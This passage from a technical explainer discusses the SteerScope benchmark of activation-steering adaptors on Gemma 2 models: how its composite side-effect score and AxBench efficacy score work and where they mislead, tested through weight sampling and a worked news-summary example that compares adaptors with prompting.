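SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, has 15 measures. One measures efficacy and eleven measure side effects. The other three cover how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the developer used. The study compared 19 ways of steering activations with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

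The side effects differ in how the study scored them:

| Scored from | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Written answers, by a judge model | Fluency, relevance, harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused |
| Written answers, by a fixed check | Easy mathematics problems, instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify |
| The probabilities of the listed options | Knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, preference for true statements, two scores for social bias |

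To combine them, the researchers subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, reverse the sign where a lower score is better, and divide by the length of the scale. The composite is the plain average of the eleven results:

composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss on measure j ÷ length of scale j)

Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.4 on the scale from 0 to 2, lowers MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55%, and lowers the share of harmful requests answered from 10% to 5%. The three contributions are 0.25, 0.05 and −0.05, which sum to 0.25. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.25 ÷ 11, or about 0.02.

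The negative term counts as an improvement and offsets the loss on MMLU, even when it comes from garbled answers.

The average also understates damage to written answers, since five of the eleven measures come from tests in which the model writes nothing. If an adaptor made every answer completely irrelevant to the question but left the other ten scores unchanged, its composite would be at most 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. None of the measures compares an answer's claims with a source text, so the composite can't detect the summary in which the factory stays open.

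### Why an adaptor can beat prompting on one score and lose on another

The most effective adaptor in SteerScope's English tests on the smaller model was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated adaptor that acts at every layer. The table below compares it with the tailored prompt. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column is the AxBench score.

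| Test | Method | Gain in target property | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model, English | Tailored prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| | A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| 2B model, four other languages | Tailored prompt | 1.029 | 0.197 | 0.016 | 0.846 |
| | A-PSR | 1.339 | 0.585 | 0.047 | 0.867 |
| 9B model, English | Tailored prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
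| | A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |

A-PSR has the better AxBench score in all three tests. But on the smaller model in English, it loses more than four times as much relevance as the prompt and nearly five times as much fluency.

The harmonic mean explains how both can be true. A relevant, fluent answer without the target property scores 0. If stronger steering adds the property in full but lowers relevance from 2 to 1, the answer scores 1.5, half a point below the maximum. The score therefore favours adaptors that steer strongly, even if they make answers somewhat less relevant.

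At the strength with the best AxBench score, however, A-PSR's composite side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one. No steering method, at any strength tested on either model, achieved higher efficacy than the tailored prompt without a larger composite side effect. So the study gives no reason to use an adaptor to someone who needs about as much of the target property as the prompt provides and values the eleven measures equally.

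This comparison is less informative for someone who needs more efficacy than the tailored prompt provides. The prompt gives only one level of efficacy, and A-PSR can exceed it. On the larger model, the fixed prompt and A-PSR had similar efficacy gains, at 1.453 and 1.410. The fixed prompt lowered relevance by 0.514 points and A-PSR by only 0.198, though the fixed prompt slightly improved fluency and A-PSR lowered it. An evaluator who cares mainly about relevance would prefer A-PSR here.

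### Do the weights matter?

Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions, recalculated the composite each time, and checked whether any method at any strength dominated the tailored prompt.

| How the weights vary | Prompt not dominated, 2B | Prompt not dominated, 9B |
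|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any set of weights equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Most of the weight on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The prompt clearly stays unbeaten even without equal weighting. But not being dominated is a weak test, because the method with the highest efficacy always passes it, however much damage it does. Random weights also can't account for faithfulness to a source, because it isn't one of the measures being weighted.

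The bottom row matters most for a real product, because its developer may care about only two or three of the measures. The news site's developer, for example, needs relevance and fluency and has little use for a score on refused requests. When the weights favored only a few measures, at least one adaptor beat the prompt on both efficacy and side effects in about one in nine draws on the smaller model.

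The individual measures also rank the methods differently. The researchers ranked the methods by each side effect and calculated the correlations between the rankings. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one. The main exception on the larger model was refusal of harmless requests, which correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures. The researchers suggest that the smaller model fails many hard test questions even without steering, so damage from steering can't show up on those questions. If that is right, part of the disagreement on the smaller model comes from insensitive tests, and the rest comes from adaptors doing different kinds of harm. Either way, an evaluator can't use one side effect to stand in for the others.

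### How far the results carry

Both models are small and date from 2024, and the results differ a good deal even between them. A-PSR's loss of relevance in English was 0.484 on the smaller model and 0.198 on the larger one. Prompting also improves with model size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the tailored prompt's score rose from about 0.7 to about 1.07, while the score for the difference-in-means method hardly changed. The gap between prompting and steering on a much larger current model could be wider or narrower than in SteerScope.

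The set-up may also have lowered some adaptors' scores. Methods that act at a single layer used layer 20 on both models. On the smaller one, Wu and colleagues found that the difference in means scored 0.30 at layer 10 but only 0.18 at layer 20. SteerScope fixed one strength per method for its tests of other languages and training data, whereas Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept. A developer with one target property would tune both the layer and the strength.

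The amount of training data can also reverse a ranking. With 144 examples per concept, A-PSR had a better AxBench score than the tailored prompt. In a separate test with 24 examples, the prompt did better, with a gain of 0.79 against A-PSR's 0.63 on the smaller model and 1.06 against 0.91 on the larger. The two tests used different sampling settings, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change. The second result is still more relevant to a developer with only two dozen examples.

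SteerScope's measure for other languages is the gain in those languages divided by the gain in English, and this ratio has the same weakness as Ding and colleagues' robustness gate. On the larger model, a linear probe had the highest ratio, 123%, with a gain of only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in other languages. A-PSR had a lower ratio, 96%, although its English gain was much larger, at 1.18.

### A comparison from start to finish

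Suppose the news site has two cheerful adaptors, P and Q, and a well-written prompt that asks for cheerfulness. The site first runs every condition on 300 articles. A summary has a fault if it is unreadable, misses the request, or contradicts the article. The last column is cheerfulness, as a fraction, multiplied by the share of summaries without a fault.

| Condition | Strength | Cheerfulness (0–100) | Summaries with a fault | Product |
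|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | | 10 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Prompted | | 50 | 6% | 0.47 |
| Adaptor P | 1 | 30 | 3% | 0.29 |
| | 2 | 50 | 7% | 0.47 |
| | 3 | 70 | 25% | 0.53 |
| | 4 | 80 | 44% | 0.45 |
| Adaptor Q | 1 | 25 | 5% | 0.24 |
| | 2 | 40 | 10% | 0.36 |
| | 3 | 60 | 14% | 0.52 |
| | 4 | 75 | 20% | 0.60 |

By the best product, Q comes first with 0.60, P second with 0.53 and the prompt last with 0.47.

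The site then plots the curves. Its editors read samples from different points on the scale, without knowing which condition produced them, and agree that a cheerfulness score of 50 is enough. At that level, the order of the three conditions is the exact reverse of the earlier one. The prompt produces faults in 6% of summaries and P in 7%. Q reaches 50 about halfway between strengths 2 and 3, where the curve suggests about 12%.

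If the editors had wanted a cheerfulness of 70, Q would have been better, at about 18% against about 25% for P. The curves cross at a cheerfulness of about 57, so neither adaptor is better in general. Q did better on the product because of its results at a level of cheerfulness the site doesn't want.

Next, before seeing any further results, the site sets its limits based on how the summaries will be used. If an editor checks each one against its article before publication, any fault takes time to fix, and the site might accept faults in up to 10% of summaries. If the summaries go straight to readers, false statements do the most harm, so the site might allow contradictions in no more than 3%. Unreadable summaries matter less in that case if a simple check for repetition can catch them and the site can publish the unsteered version instead.

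The site now retests the chosen settings on 1,000 new articles, including some from a later month and some on subjects missing from the first set. It runs Q at strength 2.5 because the earlier figure for that strength was only read off the curve. A summary with two faults is counted in the first column that applies.

| Condition | Cheerfulness | Unreadable | Misses the request | Contradicts the article | Any fault |
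|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Prompted | 51 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Adaptor P, strength 2 | 49 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Adaptor Q, strength 2.5 | 50 | 8% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

If 20 articles have a fault with both adaptors, the 5-point difference between P and Q in the last column has a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

For summaries that an editor checks, the prompt and P are within the limit, but Q is not. The prompt does at least as well as P and is easier to maintain, so the site has no reason to use an adaptor. For summaries that go straight to readers, only Q meets the limit on contradictions. Its rate is 2%, with an interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%, while P and the prompt are clearly above 3%. The site would still have to test Q together with the repetition check, because the check may miss some unreadable summaries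 and each substitution makes the output a little less cheerful.

The site should report this whole table and the curves, along with its limits, the wording of the judge's instructions and the number of settings it tried. If it had used only the column for any fault, it would have ruled Q out for both uses. With the separate columns, another publisher can apply its own limits to the same results.
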